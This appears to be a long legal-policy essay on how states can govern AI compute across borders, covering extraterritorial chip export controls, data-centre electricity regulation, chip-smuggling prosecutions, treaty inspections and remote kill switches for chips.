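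One defence is that the United States could have kept the technology at home, so it may attach conditions when it allows the technology to be exported. This argument works reasonably well against a factory that accepted the conditions when it bought the tools, but less well against the factory's customers or a factory that bought its tools before the United States imposed the condition. On the traditional view, a tool's origin does not create jurisdiction over products made with it, so the United States needs another reason to regulate them, most obviously national security.

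That makes the rule for AI chips more defensible than the one used against Seagate. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, notes that the AI-chip rule covers only chips and related goods that the government has identified as sensitive. The rule for certain companies on the Entity List covers almost any product containing a chip. In the comment's hypothetical example, it blocks the sale of a French robot vacuum cleaner to a Chinese company. The comment argues that this rule probably violates international law already, or soon will.

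### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The United States made a similar claim over energy technology in the 1980s, and its allies forced it to back down. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply the equipment. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The restrictions also applied to re-exports, so a British company could no longer ship a gas turbine with General Electric rotors there (Cogswell, 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*).

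In June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even for non-American goods, and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extension also covered existing contracts, so a European manufacturer could lose access to American goods if it delivered, or owe the Soviet buyer damages if it did not.

The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982), a formal protest sent in August, rejected each possible ground for American jurisdiction. It argued that the conduct took place in Europe and that the companies were European because they were incorporated there, whoever owned their shares. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", it said, citing decisions by courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp. It also argued that promises in private licensing contracts to obey American export law could not give the United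 States jurisdiction, and that the protective principle was unavailable because Reagan had relied on his power to control exports for reasons of foreign policy, not national security.

The European Communities also argued that the United States was contradicting its own policy. American law forbade companies in the United States to join other countries' boycotts of states friendly to it, yet the US government was now trying to get European companies to join an American boycott.

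European governments backed the protest with orders to their companies. Britain applied its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to the American re-export rules, a step that a minister called an essential legal preliminary, according to Hansard (1982). It then forbade the turbine maker John Brown and three other companies to comply with the rules. France requisitioned Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to make it deliver its compressors. The United States responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology.

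A Dutch court soon had to choose between the two sides. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them because of the American embargo. The president of the District Court in The Hague ruled against Sensor on 17 September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992).

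The judge found that Dutch law governed the contract, then considered whether international law gave any grounds for recognising the American embargo. Sensor was a Dutch company under a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States, which gave a company the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. The judge also found that a foreign-policy disagreement did not threaten American security in the sense the protective principle required, and that exporting geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would not have a direct and unlawful effect inside the United States. The judge ordered Sensor to deliver, with a penalty for each day of delay.

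The Sensor case is a useful but narrow precedent against the American rules. It was an urgent ruling by a single trial-court judge, and it concerned a subsidiary's American ownership. The judge did not have to decide whether American technology alone could support jurisdiction.

Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, after the United States and its allies reached an understanding on trade with the Soviet Union. Cogswell notes that this ended attempts to settle the legal question in court. The American government never accepted that it had broken international law. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, described the problem as a clash of foreign policies that needed a diplomatic solution. Congress was more worried about business. A House committee estimated that the pipeline controls had led to the loss of over $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs.

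Voetelink suspects that the United States learned from the 1982 dispute, since it now cites national security whenever it expands the foreign direct product rule. This justification addresses the Europeans' easiest argument, but not their objection that goods have no nationality.

### Laws that forbid compliance

The European Union made this kind of resistance permanent law in 1996, after the United States threatened foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Its blocking statute forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex. Companies can sue for losses those laws cause, and courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously damage the company or the EU.

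The annex to the EU blocking statute lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the American export rules on chips, so ASML does not break the statute by following them. The Commission could add the chip rules unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected, but the Dutch government itself restricts exports of many of the same chipmaking machines.

The statute has not given companies much protection, even against the laws it lists. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the annex, but most large European companies left Iran anyway. Deutsche Telekom, whose group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled an Iranian bank's telephone and internet services. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on the statute in a German court, but that the German court had to weigh the losses Telekom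 might suffer if it kept the bank as a customer.

In January 2021 China issued its own blocking rules, which let the Ministry of Commerce forbid compliance with a foreign law and let a Chinese company sue anyone who breaks the ban and harms it. But the rules deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, whereas American chip controls stop third countries from supplying China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China adopted that June, fits chip controls better. It forbids anyone to carry out a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions against Chinese companies, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. If the Malaysian data centre turned away its Chinese customer to satisfy Washington, it might therefore face a lawsuit in China. The customer would have trouble collecting damages if the data centre had no assets there.

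### China copies the American method

On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, that worked much like the American rules. From 1 December, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods from one foreign country to another in either of two situations:

- Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value.
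- The manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining or refining rare earths, making magnets or recycling them.

China planned to decide case by case on goods for making the most advanced chips, so a supplier of magnets for ASML's machines might have needed permission from Beijing. China's 0.1% threshold drew a lot of criticism, but Jones Day points out that the American remote-access rule has no minimum for the American content it covers.

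The second situation is a Chinese foreign direct product rule, which imitates the American one. The European Communities' objections of 1982 apply equally to it. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese controls a "global supply-chain power grab".

Weeks later, China suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026, but kept its earlier licence requirements for rare earths leaving its own territory. In exchange, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule through 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). That rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to *Out of Control*, the American government had announced by the middle of 2026 that it intended to bring the rule back in November. Neither government had repealed its rules, so both sets would return unless the governments extended the suspensions.

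*Out of Control* treats this bargain as evidence of bad faith, arguing that a government would not trade away a rule it needed for its security. That goes a bit far, because China's controls threatened the supply of magnets for American weapons, so the United States arguably gave up one security measure to protect another. But the bargain makes it harder to claim that the Affiliates Rule was indispensable.

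### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also played a part in a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the new rule would have restricted Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American government released the rule, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed almost all its shares under independent management. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption. The minister denied acting under American pressure and cited fears that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe.

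On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese business from exporting its products. About 70% of the company's chips were packaged and tested in China, so carmakers on several continents soon ran short of parts. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation into the company and kept Zhang suspended.

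Neither government needed an extraterritorial rule, because the Netherlands had authority over a company formed under Dutch law and China had authority over a factory in Guangdong. Wingtech may still argue that the Dutch treated its investment unfairly, but that would not put Dutch jurisdiction over Nexperia in doubt. For a country that hosts an essential step in the supply chain, this sort of control is legally much safer than trying to control its technology abroad.

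### Obedience and acquiescence

Companies follow American chip rules mainly because losing the American market would cost them too much, as Shivam Kumar argues in Völkerrechtsblog. Few will risk that to test whether the rules are lawful, and their governments have no obvious forum for doing so either. The United States withdrew from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1985, during its dispute with Nicaragua, so another state would need American consent, or a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction, to bring a case there. An American court might read the export statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with international law, but *Out of Control* considers challenges on that ground unlikely to succeed.

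Supporters of the American rules can argue that the rules have become lawful because other states have complied with them for years. Customary law comes from what states do and accept as law, and Dodge notes that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the 2022 chip rules as Europe had in 1982. China did protest, but a new customary rule does not require every state to agree.

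Companies' compliance with US export rules is very weak evidence that their governments accept those rules as lawful, because a company such as TSMC cannot state Taiwan's legal position. Silence from governments is stronger evidence, but the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that it shows acceptance only if a state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. An ally that depends on American protection, or is negotiating an exemption, has other reasons to keep quiet. Voetelink warns that it is easy to mistake a lack of criticism for acquiescence.

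China's October 2025 controls help the American case in one way, because China had been the strongest critic of the practice before adopting it. But the United States condemned those controls, and a practice that each government denounces when the other uses it is a poor basis for customary law. For now, the safest conclusion is that allies' silence strengthens the argument for controls on the most powerful chips, where the security concern is plausible, but does little to support rules that cover ordinary goods.

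The host country can remove much of the doubt by making its own law. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Malaysia can enforce those rules on its own territory without relying on any theory about the nationality of a chip.

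## Who may restrict electricity for data centres

The host country almost always controls a data centre's electricity, so it can limit the centre's computing without claiming any authority over the chips inside. No international organisation may ration a data centre's electricity in ordinary times, and governments have protected their control over energy more explicitly than their control over chips.

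### Sovereignty over energy

After decolonisation, many new states wanted control of the oil and minerals that foreign companies were extracting from their territory. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803* (1962) declares that peoples and nations have "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources", which they must exercise for their development and well-being. It passed by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. The resolution is not binding by itself, but in 2005 the International Court of Justice called the principle customary law.

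The principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources protects a country's decisions about its own gas, coal and rivers. It covers electricity only indirectly, because electricity is not a natural resource. Singapore imports nearly all the gas it burns, so its authority over data centres' power comes from ordinary sovereignty over the power stations and cables on its territory.

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects energy trade and investment, mainly among European and Central Asian countries. In Article 18, the parties recognise each other's sovereignty over energy resources, subject to international law. Each state keeps the right to decide where companies may extract its resources and how fast. The article does not create a regulator of electricity use. The United States, China and Malaysia never joined the treaty, and the European Union left it in June 2025.

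The EU can make binding energy law by majority vote. But under Article 194(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, its energy laws may not affect a member's right to choose between energy sources or decide the general structure of its energy supply. Environmental laws that significantly affect those choices need the agreement of every member government. These rules would probably prevent the EU from banning gas-powered data centres by majority vote. They might not prevent a limit on how much electricity each data centre may use, since that would not affect the choice of energy source.

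During the gas crisis of 2022, the EU required every member to cut electricity consumption by an average of at least 5% in selected peak hours between December 2022 and March 2023. It relied on Article 122 of the same treaty, which allows emergency measures when a product, notably energy, is in very short supply. This is probably the closest an international organisation has come to rationing electricity, but each government chose whose consumption to cut. Article 122 would be hard to use against a dangerous training run in a country with plenty of power.

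### The International Energy Agency

Western governments founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is unrelated to the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA, in 1974, after Arab producers had cut their oil supplies. Its founding treaty, available as amended in 2022 in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, contains some unusually strong duties. Members must hold emergency reserves worth 90 days of net oil imports and have plans ready to reduce consumption. In a serious shortage, they must also share oil:

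| Loss of oil supply, as a share of normal consumption | What members must do | Countries needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7% for the whole group | Each cuts consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil | 23 of 30 |
| At least 12% for the whole group | Each cuts consumption by 10%, and they share the available oil | 23 of 30 |
| More than 7% for one member | That member absorbs the first 7%, and the others make up the rest | 27 of 30 |

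These measures take effect once the IEA's staff find that a threshold has been reached or soon will be, unless the Governing Board votes to stop or change them. Every member sits on the Board, which has at most eight days to vote. Members then have 15 days to carry out the measures.

In the 2022 text, each of 30 countries has three general votes, plus extra votes based on its oil consumption. Stopping the measures in a group-wide shortage takes 68 general votes, or 23 countries, and 60% of the combined votes. Any eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, too few to stop the measures or keep them in force alone. A treaty on compute could copy this design to avoid the veto that weakens the Security Council.

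The treaty's binding duties concern only oil. It lists nuclear and hydroelectric power as subjects for cooperation, mainly to reduce dependence on imported oil. Its nearest link to data centres is the diesel for their backup generators, which a government could choose to ration as part of its cut in oil consumption.

Using Article 22 to restrict AI would stretch the treaty well beyond its purpose. The article lets the Board adopt other "appropriate emergency measures" by unanimity, but it belongs to a chapter on oil shortages. A single vote against would also defeat any such proposal, and neither China nor Malaysia is a member.

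Even IEA members' oil obligations work through national law. Under the American statute in OpenJurist's *Part B*, rules for sharing American oil with other members can take effect only in an international supply emergency, after the IEA's sharing system has been activated.

The IEA publishes forecasts and advice on data centres. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of 19 November 2026 projects that this will reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. The IEA advises governments to manage connection queues better, divide the cost of new power lines fairly and offer faster connections to data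 centres that can reduce their demand when electricity is short. It also wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use, but it has no power to require this.

### Grid operators, ministries and local councils

National and local authorities impose the restrictions that data centres actually face, usually because the grid is full. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than local grids can now support at peak times.

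- **Ireland:** Data centres use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity, and for several years the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator reopened the door to data centres that can match their demand with generators or batteries on site or nearby. After a transition, new Irish renewable projects must also cover at least 80% of their annual use.
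- **The Netherlands:** Since 2024 the government has barred very large data centres, those covering more than 10 hectares and needing at least 70 megawatts (MW), from all but two locations.
- **Singapore:** The government paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022.
- **Texas:** Under a 2025 law, new sites that need 75 MW or more must have equipment that lets the grid cut them off in an emergency.

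These authorities can act without knowing anything about AI. A Dutch planner, for example, can refuse a 100 MW data centre whether it would train AI models or store photos.

EU law also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and waste heat each year, with an exemption for defence and civil protection. The EU publishes only totals and keeps each site's figures confidential. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site has. If each H100-equivalent uses about one kilowatt, a site could hold roughly 500 of them before it had to report, about 30 times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

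The European Commission planned an energy-efficiency package for 2026 that would include a rating scheme for data centres. Efficiency rules limit how much electricity a site wastes but do not limit how much computing it does. The Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to help the EU at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

In Malaysia, supervision of electricity and chips has begun to merge. The country's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That is more than the 22,500 MW that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. The ministry evidently does not expect data centres to use all the power they have asked for. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* reports that even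 in 2050, the ministry expects them to take only 21% of a national total of 49,800 MW, or about 10,500 MW.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. He also said that operators would have to pay for capacity they reserve but do not use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Johari later limited the disclosure to chips covered by American export controls. The Digital Ministry hopes to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027.

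The plan would fill a large gap. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to name their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1,400 MW of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. But the disclosure rule follows the US list of controlled chips, so it would be less useful for an international count of compute, which would also need to include other chips.

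### Finding clusters from their electricity use

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a utility would notice such a customer but could not tell from the load alone that it was running AI. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and a cluster of 100 cannot be distinguished by its power use from millions of ordinary businesses. An owner can also avoid the utility's records by generating power on site.

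Electricity use is also a poor measure of how much computing a known site does. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100 but only about 1.4 times the rated power. A site that replaces H100s with B200s therefore gets roughly 60% more computing power from the same electricity.

Power records are more useful alongside import records, so Malaysia has good reason to collect both. If a data centre imported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 2,000, officials could ask where the other 8,000 were. The chips might still be in storage or might have been sent to China.

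Using power data in this way needs less new law than restricting the power supply. A government can order its own utilities and data centres to report the data, within its rules on privacy and trade secrets. It may need a further law or an agreement to pass a customer's records to another country. An international inspectorate could demand the records only if a treaty required members to supply them.

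The IEA's founding treaty offers a partial model. It requires members to regularly collect information from oil companies about production, stocks and prices, and to pass it to the agency. But in normal times it excludes individual sales and customer lists, which inspectors would need to find a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

Satellites can find large sites without the host country's cooperation, and international law generally does not require a country's permission to photograph it from space. The IEA already uses satellites to track data centres built for AI. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency was following 93 of them by September 2026, with a total capacity of about 17,000 MW.

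### Rationing power and cutting it off

A host government can ration electricity under its own energy and planning laws, by refusing connections or requiring large users to reduce demand at peak times. It will probably need a new law to restrict AI training in particular, because a power to protect the grid does not obviously justify limiting a data centre's supply when there is electricity to spare.

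An international body could limit electricity for data centres only under a treaty or a Security Council order under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council's petroleum cap on North Korea is an imperfect precedent, because it restricts goods crossing a border. The host government would have to enforce a cap on domestically generated electricity against its own power companies. The permitted amount would also have to fall as chips became more efficient, or the cap would allow more computing every year.

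Other countries have more influence over the power equipment that data centres need. According to the IEA, orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and some power electronics depend on materials from a few producers, notably China. A government could restrict exports of this equipment, as President Reagan did with turbines for the Siberian pipeline, but it would face the same trade rules as an exporter of chips. Those rules probably also apply to a country that stops selling electricity to a neighbour.

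Cutting off a data centre that is already running needs a firmer legal basis, such as emergency powers or a breach of the site's licence. The order would also have to cover backup generators and any on-site power plant, or the chips could keep working. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centres with 15,000 to 27,000 MW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

A government can also bar data centres from serving particular customers without restricting electricity. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities over the suspected diversion of AI chips. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data-centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that, twelve days before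 the blacklisting, Johari said he could not see what law he would use to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian arm if it had bought the chips for its own use. It is therefore unclear how firm a basis the instruction has in Malaysian law, though few operators will want to challenge it.

### Claims by foreign owners

A foreign company that loses its electricity might bring a claim under an investment treaty. Many of these treaties let investors take a government to arbitration if it expropriates their property without compensation, treats them unfairly or discriminates against them. A Japanese owner of a Malaysian data centre could use the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which includes both countries. An American owner could not use it directly, because the United States withdrew from its predecessor, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in 2017.

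Much would depend on what the government had promised. In 2005 an arbitral tribunal rejected a claim by Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of a petrol additive banned in California. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is not an expropriation unless the government gave the investor specific commitments. A company still waiting for a grid connection would therefore have a weak claim, but one that had built a data centre after a state-owned utility promised it 100 MW would have a much stronger one, especially if its local competitors kept their power.

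Malaysia could invoke the CPTPP's security exception, which covers measures that a government considers necessary to protect "its own essential security interests". This defence would be harder to make if Malaysia had acted mainly to satisfy the United States, because it would have to explain how its own security was at stake.

The Energy Charter Treaty would seldom help data-centre investors, because it protects investments in producing, transporting and selling energy, not in using it. A gas plant built to supply a data centre might qualify for protection. The treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Germany left in December 2023, so a Japanese investor that already owned such a plant there could bring a claim until 2043.

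If the investor won, the tribunal would normally award compensation rather than order the government to restore the power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early, and the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. Germany went ahead with the closures, but in 2021 it agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion to settle all their disputes over them, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall.

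## Inspection, seizure and force on another state's territory

A government can stop a data centre on its own territory by cutting the power or sending in the police. No other government may take either step there without the host state's consent, unless the Security Council has authorised it to act or it can claim self-defence. The host state may consent case by case, or in advance through a treaty.

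### Police and prosecutors

INTERPOL links the police forces of 196 countries but has no power to arrest anyone. Its best-known tool, the Red Notice, asks police everywhere to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. INTERPOL's *Red Notices* explains that a notice is not an arrest warrant and that each country decides what legal value to give it. According to *Is the United States a member of INTERPOL?*, the United States does not consider a notice alone enough for an arrest, because a notice does not meet the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment requirements.

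INTERPOL might refuse to publish a Red Notice over smuggled chips, because it publishes them only for serious ordinary crimes. It generally excludes breaches of administrative regulations, unless they help someone commit a serious crime or may involve organised crime. Exporting without a licence could count as an administrative breach, although forging papers for hundreds of servers looks more like fraud.

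Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution also bars it from any activity "of a political, military, religious or racial character". INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024) describes cases in which its staff weigh the political side of a request against the ordinary crime. China could argue that chip controls are part of a military rivalry, and American prosecutors make that argument easier when they present their cases as defending national security. INTERPOL does refuse requests on this ground. When Bosnia sought a Red Notice for the former separatist leader Milorad Dodik over an alleged attack on the constitutional order, INTERPOL found the request incompatible with Article 3, according to a Serbian government statement quoted in Red Notice Law Journal (2026).

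Prosecutors who need evidence from abroad usually ask for mutual legal assistance. The other government then questions the witness or seizes the servers, using its own officers and its own law. The United States and Malaysia have had a mutual legal assistance treaty since 2009. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, which should help meet this requirement. Before then, sending such a chip on to China may have broken only American law.

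*United States v. Liaw*, which prosecutors filed in Manhattan on 17 March 2026, shows how much cross-border enforcement depends on where the suspects are. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that they arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company fronting for buyers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the usual route, from the United States to Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and from there to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million, sold within a few weeks in spring 2025, allegedly reached China. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

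American officers arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and must testify if prosecutors ask, while Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not belong to INTERPOL. An American court would probably try Chang even if agents kidnapped him, because in 1992 the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whom people working for American agents had abducted from Mexico. But abducting someone from another country without that country's consent breaches international law, even if an American court allows the trial.

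Taiwan can prosecute smugglers itself. In August 2026 its prosecutors indicted nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, alleging that 74 of the 130 servers had entered China. No Taiwanese or American court can get those servers back without China's help.

### Export checks abroad

The US Commerce Department also sends officials to foreign warehouses to check that exported goods are where the buyer promised they would be. These officials need the host government's permission and the company's cooperation, and their leverage is the department's power to restrict future exports to the company. Under a policy of October 2022, the department can add a company to a list of unverified customers if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60 days.

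A right to enter a warehouse is of little use if inspectors can look only at the outside of the servers. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly filled its warehouses with thousands of dummy servers that could not compute anything. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the defendants arranged a "friendly" auditor and false leases for data-centre space. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. That December, the day before an American official arrived, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the official's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

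Switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed the trick, and an agreement on export checks could give inspectors the right to request such a test. It could also oblige the host to pass on what it knows. In another case, prosecutors allege that a Californian dealer, Greg Lui, sent 27 servers with H100 chips to Kuala Lumpur. An associate then told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If so, someone in the host government had written information that could have been passed on.

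### Inspection by treaty

A treaty can require a country to admit inspectors, but they still cannot force their way in. Routine nuclear inspections cover agreed points in facilities that the country has declared. If the country's information is inadequate, the IAEA may demand a special inspection of other places, and its board can declare the matter urgent.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. The agency demanded a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors never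 got the access they had demanded. The commentary to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the demand as a precedent but doesn't mention that North Korea refused it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so Wasil's description of inspections starting within 12 hours of notification is imprecise. The host can also cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

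No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how its spies found the site, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. National law can also weaken the duty to accept inspections. The American statute that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

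The draft superintelligence agreement borrows the challenge inspection in its Article X, but changes who can stop it:

| | Nuclear special inspection | Chemical challenge inspection | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | IAEA | Any member | Any member, or the Executive Council itself |
| Votes needed | None, but the board can make access urgent | None; 31 of 41 council members can stop it within 12 hours | Both the United States and China must agree |
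| Deadline for access | No fixed number of hours | Up to 108 hours after the team lands | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 in each country |

Under the chemical treaty, an inspection of a Russian site would go ahead unless 31 other council members voted to stop it, and Russia would have no vote. Under the draft, China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own territory alone. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors, so it could cause delays by objecting to names. Article X could therefore be used to inspect other countries, but China and the United States, the two that matter most, would be inspected only if they decided it was worthwhile.

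The 24-hour deadline makes sense for computing because, at the chip speed the draft assumes, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. While officials waited for access, they could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, which would make it hard to remove servers. But they could not stop someone inside from deleting the records of a training run.

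A government would need to know where to look before requesting an inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though Epoch was looking only for large sites. Epoch traced many more chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

The draft treaty relies heavily on spying and informants to fill this gap. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country can grant asylum on its own territory without anyone's permission, so asylum is one of the few enforcement tools that would work equally well against countries outside the treaty.

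### Switching chips off from abroad

An inspector has to enter the building that houses the chips, but someone with the right code might be able to stop the chips from another continent by using a kill switch. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which four include kill switches and six include challenge inspections. It covers only technical feasibility and expressly leaves out legal and sovereignty problems.

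Ansari describes a design in which thousands of tiny security blocks on a chip each hold an allowance of computing. When the allowance is used up, the chip stops until it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty signed now could therefore not rely on them for the chips already in Malaysia.

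Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. If Nvidia held it, the American government could order the company to refuse a renewal. A treaty organisation could hold the key only if its founding treaty allowed it. Malaysia could also hold the key for chips on its own territory, which would raise no sovereignty problem but would do little to reassure outsiders.

If Malaysia has not consented, the legal position depends on the method. A supplier that stops renewing licences is legally much like one that stops sending spare parts. Nvidia already gives diverted systems no service or support, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. A foreign agency that sends a shutdown command into a Malaysian data centre is much closer to enforcing its law on Malaysian territory, which the *Lotus* judgment forbids. Malaysia could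 respond to either by banning chips with such controls from its market.

Governments disagree about whether remote interference breaches sovereignty by itself. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law has no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, only the narrower ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. France and the Netherlands took the opposite view a year later. Remotely disabling a country's chips to force it to change its AI policy would probably be unlawful even on the British view. On the French view, sending the command to disable them could itself breach sovereignty, whatever the reason.

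In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches. A country that suspects foreign control over its chips has a good reason to buy from Huawei instead, so a remote switch might reduce the number of chips that the switch could control.

### Stopping shipments on the way

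Seizing goods in transit at sea is also legally difficult, because a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without that country's consent in only a few situations, which include suspected piracy, slave trading and lack of nationality, but not chip smuggling.

A lawful boarding does not always give a state the right to seize the cargo. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, a ship flying no flag, and found North Korean Scud missiles under its cargo of cement. The United States, which had asked for the operation, let the missiles go on to Yemen because it had no legal ground to keep them.

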